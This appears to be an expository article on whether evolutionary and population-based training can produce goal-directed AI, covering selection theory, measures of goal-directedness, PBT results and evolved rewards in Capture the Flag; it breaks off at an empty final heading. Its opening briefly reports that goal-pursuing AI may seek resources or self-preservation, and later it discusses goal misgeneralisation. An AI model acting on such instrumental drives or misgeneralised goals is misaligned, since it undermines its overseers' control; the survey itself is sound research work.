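# Whether evolutionary training can produce goal-directed AI, and the conditions it needs

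## Selection, learning and what counts as a goal

In evolutionary training, designers build AI systems by scoring a population of candidate programs and replacing the poor performers with altered copies of the good ones. The programs are often neural networks that play a game or steer a simulated robot. The idea comes from biology, where a similar but undirected process produced animals that hunt, flee and plan. That precedent is one reason to think evolutionary training might also produce agents that pursue goals. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that a system which competently pursues a goal can behave badly outside the conditions its designers anticipated, and that it may seek resources or its own preservation as a means to that goal.

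Whether evolutionary training can produce goal-directed AI depends partly on experimental results and partly on what "selection", "learning" and "goal" mean. These words have fairly exact senses, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between them.

### What selection requires

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and fitness is heritable, so successful parents tend to have successful offspring. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the last principle is slightly wrong, because offspring need to inherit the trait, not the fitness. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. Godfrey-Smith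 (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, therefore works mostly from Lewontin's later wording: variation, heredity, and unequal reproduction among the variants.

A toy population of ten programs illustrates all three. Each program steers a simulated mouse along a corridor with cheese at one end, which is the left or the right equally often. A program is a single number, its probability of turning towards the cheese. Each program runs through 100 corridors, and its fitness (the quantity that decides which members leave copies) is the number of times it reaches the cheese. Ignoring luck, a program with the number 0.70 scores 70. The top five scorers then leave two copies each, one exact and one with its number shifted up or down by 0.05 or 0.10. The bottom five leave none, and the ten copies replace the old population.

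| Population | The ten programs' numbers | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After one generation | 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After two generations | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The population starts out doing no better than chance and ends up reaching the cheese two times in three. This improvement stops if any of the requirements is removed. Ten identical programs that copy exactly will stay identical. If every copy drew a fresh random number between 0.30 and 0.70, the average would fall back towards 0.50 each time, however strict the scoring. If all ten programs left one copy each, the shifts up and down would not move the average in any particular direction.

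Deletion alone cannot produce a program better than the best one already in the population. Removing the bottom five at the start raises the average to 0.60, but the best score stays at 0.70. The later scores of 0.80 and 0.90 both came from altered copies. Godfrey-Smith similarly concludes that culling, in which some individuals die and none reproduce, is part of evolution by natural selection but does not amount to it.

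The requirements are also looser than the word "evolution" suggests. Lewontin pointed out that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. They don't include competition for scarce resources either. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The programs in the corridor example never meet, and contests between agents, though prominent in AI work, are only one of many ways to produce a score. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random and that natural and artificial selection don't differ in any theoretically important way. A population in a data centre can therefore literally evolve by selection, even when engineers set the fitness.

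### Learning from reward

None of the ten programs learned anything. Each kept its number for life, and all the improvement happened between generations. Reinforcement learning, the other main ingredient of the systems at issue, improves an agent from its own experience. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a chapter on key concepts in an online course, describes the basic loop. The agent receives an observation of the world and takes an action, and a reward signal gives it a number for how good or bad the current state is. The sum of these rewards over a run is the return. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy, in practice usually a neural network with a long list of adjustable numbers, θ. Training aims to raise the expected return, J(θ). The algorithm runs the policy for a while, estimates for each adjustable number whether a slight increase would raise or lower J, and shifts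 them all a little in the better direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α∇J(θ)

Here ∇J(θ) is the gradient, the list of estimated slopes, and α sets the step size. The update makes actions that tended to precede high returns more likely.

A single corridor program trained this way, with a reward of 1 for each piece of cheese, could start at 0.50 and gradually rise without rivals or copies. Selection among whole agents uses much coarser information, because one total per agent doesn't show which of perhaps thousands of actions earned the points. In its simplest form, it also tries changes at random, whereas a gradient gives a direction. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to need less experience when rewards arrive at every step. But selection doesn't need gradients, so engineers can use it on anything they can score, copy and alter, including the settings of the learning algorithm itself.

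Selection and learning combine easily. In population-based training, many networks learn by gradient descent while a supervising program periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. The copies inherit what their parents learned, which does not happen in genetic inheritance, but Lewontin's and Godfrey-Smith's accounts of natural selection allow it.

OpenAI's chapter, like most introductions, describes maximising return as the agent's goal. This is harmless as a description of what the training algorithm pushes towards, but whether the finished network pursues return is disputed, and calling return the network's goal assumes that it does.

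### When a system counts as having a goal

An agent counts as goal-directed here if it changes its actions to reach the same outcome when circumstances change. A program that turns towards cheese, whether the cheese is on the left or the right, meets this definition, at least in a small way. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require consciousness or a feeling of wanting anything.

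The best-known defence of judging goals by behaviour is Daniel Dennett's. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. With the best machines, it is impractical to predict them from the physics of the circuits or the design of the program. The opponent can still predict them by assuming that the computer has certain information about the board and aims to win, then working out the most rational move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On this view, a system is an intentional system if we can reliably explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whatever its internal workings.

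Dennett tied the intentional stance to evolution from the beginning. He argued that if we landed on a distant planet and found unfamiliar creatures shaped by natural selection, we may assume that they respond suitably to the more common events in their surroundings. We could then begin to ascribe to them whatever aims would serve survival and propagation. This is a good argument from selection to goals, but it covers only common events, so it gives no assurance about what the creatures will do in a situation their ancestors never met.

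One worry is that the stance attributes goals too easily. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, raised it with the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that the supposition adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do. A thermostat is a borderline case. Describing it as having beliefs and goals is slightly justified, and would be more so if it had more ways to sense the cold and respond to it.

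Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, offer a sharper, causal criterion, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time and choosing left succeeds 70%. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches to left counts as an agent.

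Their failing case is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Most trained policies fail this criterion, an awkward consequence for AI that Kenton and colleagues accept. A policy is frozen once training ends, so it will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. For example, if the steering of the corridor program that turns towards the cheese were swapped, so that "left" moved the mouse right, the program would keep moving the mouse away from the cheese. A network with memory is a harder case, since it might adapt to the swap during a run. The policy together with the process that trained it does pass, because retraining under the new conditions would produce a different policy. A breeding population together with the machinery that scores and copies it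 passes for the same reason. It is therefore fairly easy to find goal-directedness in evolutionary training as a whole, but harder to establish how much of it is in the individual agents after the copying stops.

Can one measure it? MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They compare how well two hypotheses predict a system's actions: that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence, and that it acts at random. For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the sum (in natural logarithms) is

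0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 and a random one scores 0. A system that cannot affect an outcome also scores 0 for it, so the lectern probably does too. The best of the ten corridor programs went from 0.08 to 0.37 in two generations. However, the worst of the original ten also scored 0.08, because it turned away from the cheese 70% of the time and steady avoidance is as predictable as steady pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this property and note that a change of sign would remove it. In the toy population, at least, two programs with equal scores for goal-directedness had opposite outcomes under selection, so fitness must be different from goal-directedness.

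Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measure is objective. Part of their argument is that for any description of a goal, a slightly more detailed one fits the same behaviour. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. They also point out that the standard models assume a single agent in an otherwise passive world. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and on whether the other is bluffing, so exact calculation soon becomes intractable. This is a problem for research on populations of agents that train against each other.

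The point about description seems right, and it limits what any experiment can establish, but some attributions of goals are still better than others. An investigator who names the outcome and the range of changes in advance can test whether the behaviour persists across that range. Dennett similarly held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts behaviour is a matter of fact.

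Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that misses the cheese may lack the goal or only the skill to reach it. To separate the two, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities on subtasks and then checks how fully the model uses them towards its given goal. Most of the models tested did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that a system with some other goal may behave well because doing so happens to serve that goal. They find no established method for attributing goals reliably, and they argue that tests of an agent's goals should examine the network's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

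### Three claims in one sentence

"Evolution could produce goal-directed AI" may mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for the others.

The claim that evolutionary training can produce goal-directed AI may mean only that selection can produce skill at a goal people have set. The designers choose the outer objective, which is whatever the selection process scores, and the population gets better at it. The ten programs already do this.

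A stronger reading is that the agents acquire an aim of their own that persists after copying stops and conditions change. High scores do not establish this. If the cheese lies on the right in nine out of ten training corridors, a program that always turns right, without sensing anything, scores 90. So does a program that senses the cheese and turns towards it 90% of the time, so selection on the score cannot separate them. If the cheese is then on the left nine times out of ten, the program that senses it still scores 90, while the other scores 10. An agent may also keep competently pursuing something that merely accompanied the cheese in training, such as its colour, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

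The most ambitious reading is that evolution could go on supplying new goals without end. This is a claim about the process and not about any one agent in it, and it needs a definition of "without end" that does not count mere churning. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose one. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, behaviours or policies, and an observer tries to predict them from those seen so far. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the artifact of time T after watching up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

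- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict always lies ahead.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Watching for longer makes the same artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty criterion because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it stays surprising but fails the learnability criterion, because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

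Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long they watch. No finite experiment can confirm that novelty will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited range of tasks and the limited size of the network.

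They also count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended, because during training it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that they could learn from. That is a reasonable use of their definition, but AlphaGo's goal of winning at Go never changed. A system can keep finding new strategies forever while pursuing a single fixed goal, so open-endedness would support the most ambitious claim only if the novel, learnable artifacts were themselves goals.

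## Replacing weak agents with altered copies of strong ones

Training a neural network depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that the training itself does not adjust, such as the step size α in the gradient formula. A common way to find good ones is to launch many training runs with different settings and keep the best. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) proposed making the runs compete while they are still going. Their method, population-based training (PBT), has become popular for training agents by reinforcement learning.

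### The algorithm line by line

Each member of the population has weights θ (its network's adjustable numbers), settings h, a latest score p and a count t of the steps it has taken. All members train in parallel, and each repeats the same loop:

1. θ ← step(θ | h). The member takes one step of gradient learning under its current settings.
2. p ← eval(θ). It measures its score. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, this was the average reward over its last ten episodes, or runs of the game.
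3. ready(p, t, P). It checks whether it has trained for long enough since the last check against the population P. If not, it returns to line 1. The wait in these experiments was between 1 and 10 million steps.
4. h′, θ′ ← exploit(h, θ, p, P). It compares itself with the rest of the population. If it is doing badly, it discards its weights and settings and takes those of a better member.
5. h, θ ← explore(h′, θ′, P). A member that has just copied alters the copied settings, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and measures its score again.

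The member then publishes its new state and goes back to line 1. When training ends, the algorithm returns the weights with the highest score. It needs no central controller, because members can read each other's scores and saved weights from a shared file store.

A copy inherits both the weights and the settings of its donor. The settings then mutate randomly, while the weights change only through gradient learning. Because the inherited weights are learned, the process is Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life. If copies inherited only the settings, every generation would have to learn the task from the beginning.

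When agents inherit weights, selection copies the whole network, including habits that did nothing to raise the donor's score. A population can therefore come to share those habits along with the skills that did raise it.

The score in line 2 can differ from the quantity that the gradient step improves, although Jaderberg and colleagues note that the two should be correlated. In one experiment, they selected translation networks on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient training usually cannot optimise directly. PBT reached a BLEU score of 22.65, compared with 22.30 for a heavily hand-tuned baseline. In DeepMind's later Capture the Flag work, the settings that mutate also included the agents' own rewards.

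### Why copying helps

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with two workers, each of which holds just two numbers, θ0 and θ1. The true score is

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ0² + θ1²)

so the best possible score is 1.2, at [0, 0]. Both workers start at [0.9, 0.9], where the score is −0.42. They can read off their true score but don't know its formula, so they climb a substitute:

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h0θ0² + h1θ1²)

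Worker A has h = [1, 0], so its gradient moves only θ0. Worker B has h = [0, 1], so its gradient moves only θ1. If they train separately, A brings θ0 to zero while θ1 stays at 0.9, and its score can never exceed 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. B gets stuck at the same score because its θ0 stays at 0.9.

In the table, the weaker worker now copies the stronger one's position every four steps but keeps its own direction. The step size is 0.05, so each step shrinks the worker's own coordinate by a tenth.

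| Steps | Worker A: position, score | Worker B: position, score | Who copies | Best score without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.90, 0.90], −0.42 | [0.90, 0.90], −0.42 | – | −0.42 |
| 4 | [0.59, 0.90], 0.04 | [0.90, 0.59], 0.04 | Tie; B copies A | 0.04 |
| 8 | [0.39, 0.90], 0.24 | [0.59, 0.59], 0.50 | A copies B | 0.24 |
| 12 | [0.39, 0.59], 0.70 | [0.59, 0.39], 0.70 | Tie; B copies A | 0.33 |
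| 16 | [0.25, 0.59], 0.79 | [0.39, 0.39], 0.90 | A copies B | 0.36 |

At step 4, B copies A's progress on θ0, and by step 8 it has added its own progress on θ1. By step 24 the better worker scores 1.07, and the score keeps approaching 1.2. If B had also copied A's direction unaltered, both workers would have pushed only on θ0 and stopped at 0.39. In the original version, the copier also perturbs its direction slightly. Jaderberg and colleagues found that this adds a little, but that most of the gain comes from copying positions.

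### Results with real agents

Their reinforcement-learning experiments compared PBT with random search, in which the same number of workers each draw their settings once and train alone for the same number of steps. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance with PBT and 93% with random search, using 40 workers. PBT improved the score on twelve levels, left one unchanged and lowered two slightly. On four Atari games with 80 workers, it raised the average from 147% to 181% of human performance, and the Ms. Pac-Man score from 6,506 to 9,001. On six StarCraft II mini-games with 30 workers, the gain was small, from 36% to 39% of human performance.

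To find out which part of the copying matters, researchers ran 20 workers on four of the DeepMind Lab levels. In one version, workers copied and mutated settings but kept their own weights. In another, workers copied weights but never changed their settings.

| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
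| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels. Copying weights alone beat it on two, and copying settings alone beat it on one. Four levels are a small sample, but these results suggest that the toy example, in which copying positions produced nearly all the improvement, understates the value of mutation.

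In *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, Wu, Wei and Wu (2020) also tested population based training (PBT) on Go. They trained 16 agents, ranked them by a round-robin tournament and replaced the bottom three with altered copies of the top three. When they switched off mutation on the small 9×9 board, one of the two settings that mutation normally alters became identical across the whole population within 15 rounds, and the agents played worse than with full PBT. On the full-size board, they started from a network that had stopped improving and won 47% of its games against the open-source program ELF OpenGo. PBT raised its win rate to 74%, while another 100 rounds of ordinary training did not improve it.

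Some of PBT's advantage comes from luck. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, and when one agent happens to find something useful, copying spreads it to others. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, isolated this effect by giving 32 agents identical, fixed settings and copying only weights. On two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the population outperformed 32 agents that trained alone, but on other tasks it did worse than them.

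### Who replaces whom

Jaderberg and colleagues tried three replacement rules. Under truncation, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. Under binary tournament, each member picks another at random and copies it if its score is better. Under the t-test rule, each member also picks another at random, but copies it only if the other's last ten episodes are better by a statistically significant margin.

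The rules change the population by very different amounts. If 40 members are all ready at once, truncation replaces 8. A tournament replaces 20 on average, and many of those copy a partner that is only slightly better or is itself near the bottom. The t-test guards best against noise, since a partner with a couple of lucky episodes will usually fail it. Truncation did slightly better than tournaments in training image generators, and preliminary Atari runs also favored truncation, but the comparison left out the t-test.

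Caution seems to matter more for language models, because engineers often keep validation runs small to save computation, which makes the scores noisy. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) let only the bottom quarter of a population change. A member of that quarter that trails the best by more than a first threshold gets new settings but keeps its weights. It copies another member's weights only if it trails by more than a second, larger threshold, because frequent copying reduces diversity. They also compare members at equal amounts of computing time, so that none can win just by having used more.

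With eight learners, this version beat eight independent runs with the same model and budget on all four benchmarks, which covered puzzles, mixed reasoning problems and two kinds of tool use. When Xu and colleagues deliberately started from poor settings on the puzzles, the population kept improving while the independent runs lost their early gains.

### Greed

PBT selects members by their current scores, so it can discard choices that are best in the long run but score worse for a while. The standard example is the learning rate (the step size α). Training usually works best when the learning rate stays high for a long time and drops late. But lowering it at any stage raises the score immediately, so members that lower it early win the next comparison and replace members that would have done better in the end.

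Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. A network trained on the learning-rate schedule that PBT found reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for one trained on a hand-tuned schedule.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. One group runs ordinary, greedy PBT. For a member of any other group, a separate worker called an evaluator copies the member's weights, trains them with the settings of the next greedier group and records how fast the score rises. That rate determines the member's fitness. A network with a high learning rate and mediocre accuracy can survive because its weights improve quickly once the evaluator lowers the learning rate. If the evaluator's network is clearly improving faster than the best member of the greedier group,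 that member copies the evaluator's weights.

FIRE PBT reached 76.5%, matching the hand-tuned schedule, and also beat PBT on two simulated robot tasks. It relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption and prefer to let some agents train longer before evaluating them.

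How PBT compares with random search depends heavily on the length of training. After 50 million steps on Walker2D, PBT with 32 agents scored 3,822 and random search 3,309. After a billion steps, PBT had risen only to 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. Random search also finished ahead on three of the other four tasks. In the Humanoid task, a simulated body can settle into running on one leg. Most changes to that gait lower the reward at first, so if PBT compares scores every million steps, the population may never leave it.

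Copying less often makes PBT less greedy but lets poor agents waste computation for longer. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) points out that PBT with an infinite interval between copyings is random search. Doulazmi and colleagues instead run four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A slow group may take weights from a faster one but not its settings, which protects it from inheriting learning rates that have fallen too early. This version scored 9,545 on Walker2D and came first on all five tasks.

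More sophisticated mutation doesn't remove the greediness. Several variants replace random changes to the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which predicts good settings from past results. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) found that these variants tend to be greedier than the originals. The proofs show only that their returns approach those of the greedy schedule, although earlier work had claimed they approach those of the optimal one. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025), by the same researchers, describes a method that starts with a short interval between replacements and restarts with a longer one whenever progress stalls. Averaged over eight tasks, this method matched or beat five earlier variants.

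### Loss of diversity

Each replacement removes one network and duplicates another, so a line of descent can die out but never reappear. In both family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, all the final agents descended from a single initial one. The dozens of agents at the end of a PBT run are therefore not independent attempts at the task. If their common ancestor had learned to pursue something other than the score, they may well pursue it too.

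Small populations reach this point sooner. With 10 workers, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games, though by less than the spread between repeated runs. With 80, it beat random search on all four, scoring 3,018 against 2,055 on Amidar, for example. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20 to 40 members, with diminishing returns beyond that. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, a population of 20 used roughly three times as much computation as a population of 5.

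### What the two-time-scale analysis proves

In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) model a simplified PBT mathematically. Gradient training in their model is noisy. Members copy a donor with probability proportional to exp(F), where F is the donor's fitness, and every copy's settings change slightly at random. They prove that as the population grows without limit and copying becomes continuous, the randomness averages out. The distribution of weights and settings across the population then follows a deterministic equation, with one term for training and one for selection and mutation.

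They then suppose that training is much faster than copying. The weights of members with settings h have time to settle into a stable distribution, μ(θ | h), and only the settings continue to evolve. Selection now acts on an effective fitness:

F̄(h) = log ∫ exp(F(θ, h)) μ(θ | h) dθ

Suppose half the networks trained under some setting score 1 and the other half score 3. Their average score is 2, but the setting's effective fitness is log((e¹ + e³)/2) = 2.43. This setting would spread faster than one whose networks always score 2.3, so selection in this model favors settings that sometimes produce high scores by chance.

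Their convergence theorem assumes that a single setting h* has the highest effective fitness, that the initial population extends to it, and that selection is strong enough. It also requires some conditions on the shape of F̄. The population's average setting m(t) then satisfies

|m(t) − h*|² ≤ e^(−t) |m(0) − h*|² + (1 − e^(−t)) δ/2

where δ is a tolerance chosen in advance, and one unit of time is the time in which each member undergoes one replacement on average. If the squared distance starts at 1 and δ is 0.02, the average is within the tolerance by t = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, or fewer than five replacements per member.

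These assumptions rule out both of PBT's practical failures. If the weights settle fully before each comparison, no setting can win through a short-term boost that harms later performance. An infinite population also never loses its last member near h*. Borghi and colleagues leave finite populations to future work, and their simulations used between 100 and 100,000 members, while the experiments above used at most 80. The theorem helps explain why PBT can find good settings, but it can't be used to work out how often to copy in a population of 20 networks.

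One simulation reuses the true score 1.2 − (θ0² + θ1²), but each member's gradient training aims at the wrong point. A member with the setting h0 trains towards [h0, h0] instead of [0, 0]. With h0 = 0.3, it settles around [0.3, 0.3] and scores about 1.02. The population's median score jumps at every round of copying, then falls until the next as training pulls each member back towards its mistaken target. Over many rounds, selection moves the targets close to zero, although no member trains on the true score.

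## Letting selection shape the agents' rewards

In that simulation, selection corrected what the members were training towards. It can also correct the reward that reinforcement learning agents train towards. The supervising program selects agents on a rare outcome that the designers care about, such as winning a match. The most successful agents pass on their reward, which does not have to resemble that outcome. It is built from more frequent events, such as picking up a flag, so their copies can learn from many signals per match instead of one.

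### Early work on evolved rewards

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that rated how good its current situation was. The second network stayed the same for life, while the first learned to repeat actions that led to better-rated situations. Nobody scored the creatures, so a rating network spread only if it helped its owners survive and reproduce. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) uses a similar setup, in which agents inherit their reward functions and have more children if they keep up their energy.

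Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward selection ought to favour. They define the best reward function as the one with the highest expected fitness across the environments an agent may meet:

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over all reward functions r

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from r in one of those environments, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

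In their main example, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger adds one to its fitness, and water adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and an agent that has drunk becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues did not evolve a reward for this world. They tried all 3,240 reward functions on a grid of values, and the best one was:

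| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A meal prevents hunger for only one step, so the agent spends nearly all its life in the top row. There, thirst reduces its reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one also penalised thirst. The most literal translation of fitness, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Rewards that made avoiding thirst too attractive also did badly, and fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of about 0.04.

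The penalty probably helps because it gives the agent feedback for drinking before the agent has discovered that drinking lets it eat. The best reward therefore depends on how the agent learns as well as on what counts as fitness. The link between thirst and eating is the same in every environment, so it can go into the reward, but the location of the water varies, so each agent has to learn it.

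### Two objectives in Capture the Flag

DeepMind used the same idea on a much larger scale. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and a capture counts only if the team's own flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Training matches were two against two, on maps that varied from match to match.

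An agent acts 15 times a second, so it makes 4,500 decisions per match and gets one result. Training also discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so a win that is still a minute away counts for 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001 of its value. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore split the problem into two objectives:

J_inner(π | w) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

J_outer(w, φ) = E[P(π's team wins)], where π is the policy that results from training on J_inner with w and φ

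In these formulas, ρₜ is the game event at step t, w is a table that gives each event a reward, γ is the discount factor of 0.99 and φ is the training settings. The averages are over maps, teammates and opponents. Reinforcement learning raises J_inner for each agent, while population-based training raises J_outer by changing w and φ. Suppose w gives 1 for picking up a flag and 6 for capturing it. An agent that picks up the flag now and captures it ten seconds (150 steps) later has a discounted return of 1 + 6 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 2.33, whether or not its team wins.

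The table w covers 13 events, for some of which the ordinary game also awards points:

| Event | Points in the ordinary game | Sign of the initial reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures, picks up or returns a flag | 6, 1, 1 | + |
| A teammate captures, picks up or returns a flag | 5, 0, 0 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent with or without the flag | 2, 1 | + |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0, 0, 0 | − |
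| An opponent tags the agent with or without the flag | 0, 0 | − |

The inner objective never rewards an agent for the result of a match, so the result affects the agent only through selection.

### How the rewards evolved

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once. Each agent's rewards began with the signs in the table and random sizes between 0.1 and 10. Teammates and opponents came from the same population, mostly from agents of similar skill. For instance, an agent that the first player was expected to beat five times in six was about a seventh as likely to join the match as one of equal skill.

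To decide on replacements, the supervising program periodically compared each agent with another one. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns past results into predictions. If D is the difference between two teams' total ratings, the first team's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The program estimated the chance that two copies of one agent would beat two copies of the other, and the threshold for copying was 70%. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to D = 400 log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. Each team contains two copies, so the agents would differ by about 74 points. The rule is worded ambiguously in the preprint. The losing agent copies the better one if an agent's estimated chance is "less than 70%", which taken literally would include two equally good agents. The rule makes more sense if the weaker agent copied only when the stronger one had at least a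 70% chance of winning.

The copy inherited the stronger agent's network, rewards and settings. Each reward and setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, except for one setting that the program redrew from a fixed range. The agent then trained for 1,000 games before it could be replaced by a copy again. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, so this could happen at most about 450 times per agent. If the program decided each change independently, about half of all copies (0.95¹³) inherited all 13 rewards unaltered.

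Such mutations were small compared with the hundredfold range of the starting values, and a 20% change can never turn a positive reward into a negative one. Selection could therefore make an agent nearly indifferent to its teammate's captures in training, but it could not turn those captures into a punishment. The designers had chosen the list of events and decided which were good and which were bad.

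Within these limits, the rewards changed during training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Agents commonly followed a teammate midway through training, then mostly stopped. They defended their home base more towards the end, when the penalty for opposing captures was high. The timing is consistent with the new rewards causing the new behaviour, but the agents' opponents were also improving, which could have made defence more useful anyway.

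### What the evolved rewards added

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the agent. One played only against copies of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It learned nothing, and its rating stayed close to a randomly acting agent's. The same agent did learn when its reward was the ordinary game's points, but it levelled off below strong human players.

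These comparisons show that the agents needed frequent rewards, but the game's own points supplied those without evolution. Isolating what evolution added requires comparing two populations that differ only in where their rewards came from. Jaderberg and colleagues report such a comparison for fetch, a variant in which two teammates collect flags without opponents. None of the agents below had trained on fetch.

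| Agent | Rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, self-play | Ordinary game points | 9 |
| Population of 30 | Ordinary game points | 14 |
| Population of 30 | Evolved | 23 |
| Population of 30, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

In Fetch, evolved rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, and adding the two-speed network, which helps an agent use its memory, raised it to 37. The game's scripted bots scored 14. The evolved rewards were clearly useful, but the network's architecture contributed at least as much. Fetch tests navigation and cooperation but not combat, so these results are weak evidence about rewards for tagging.

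### Matches against people

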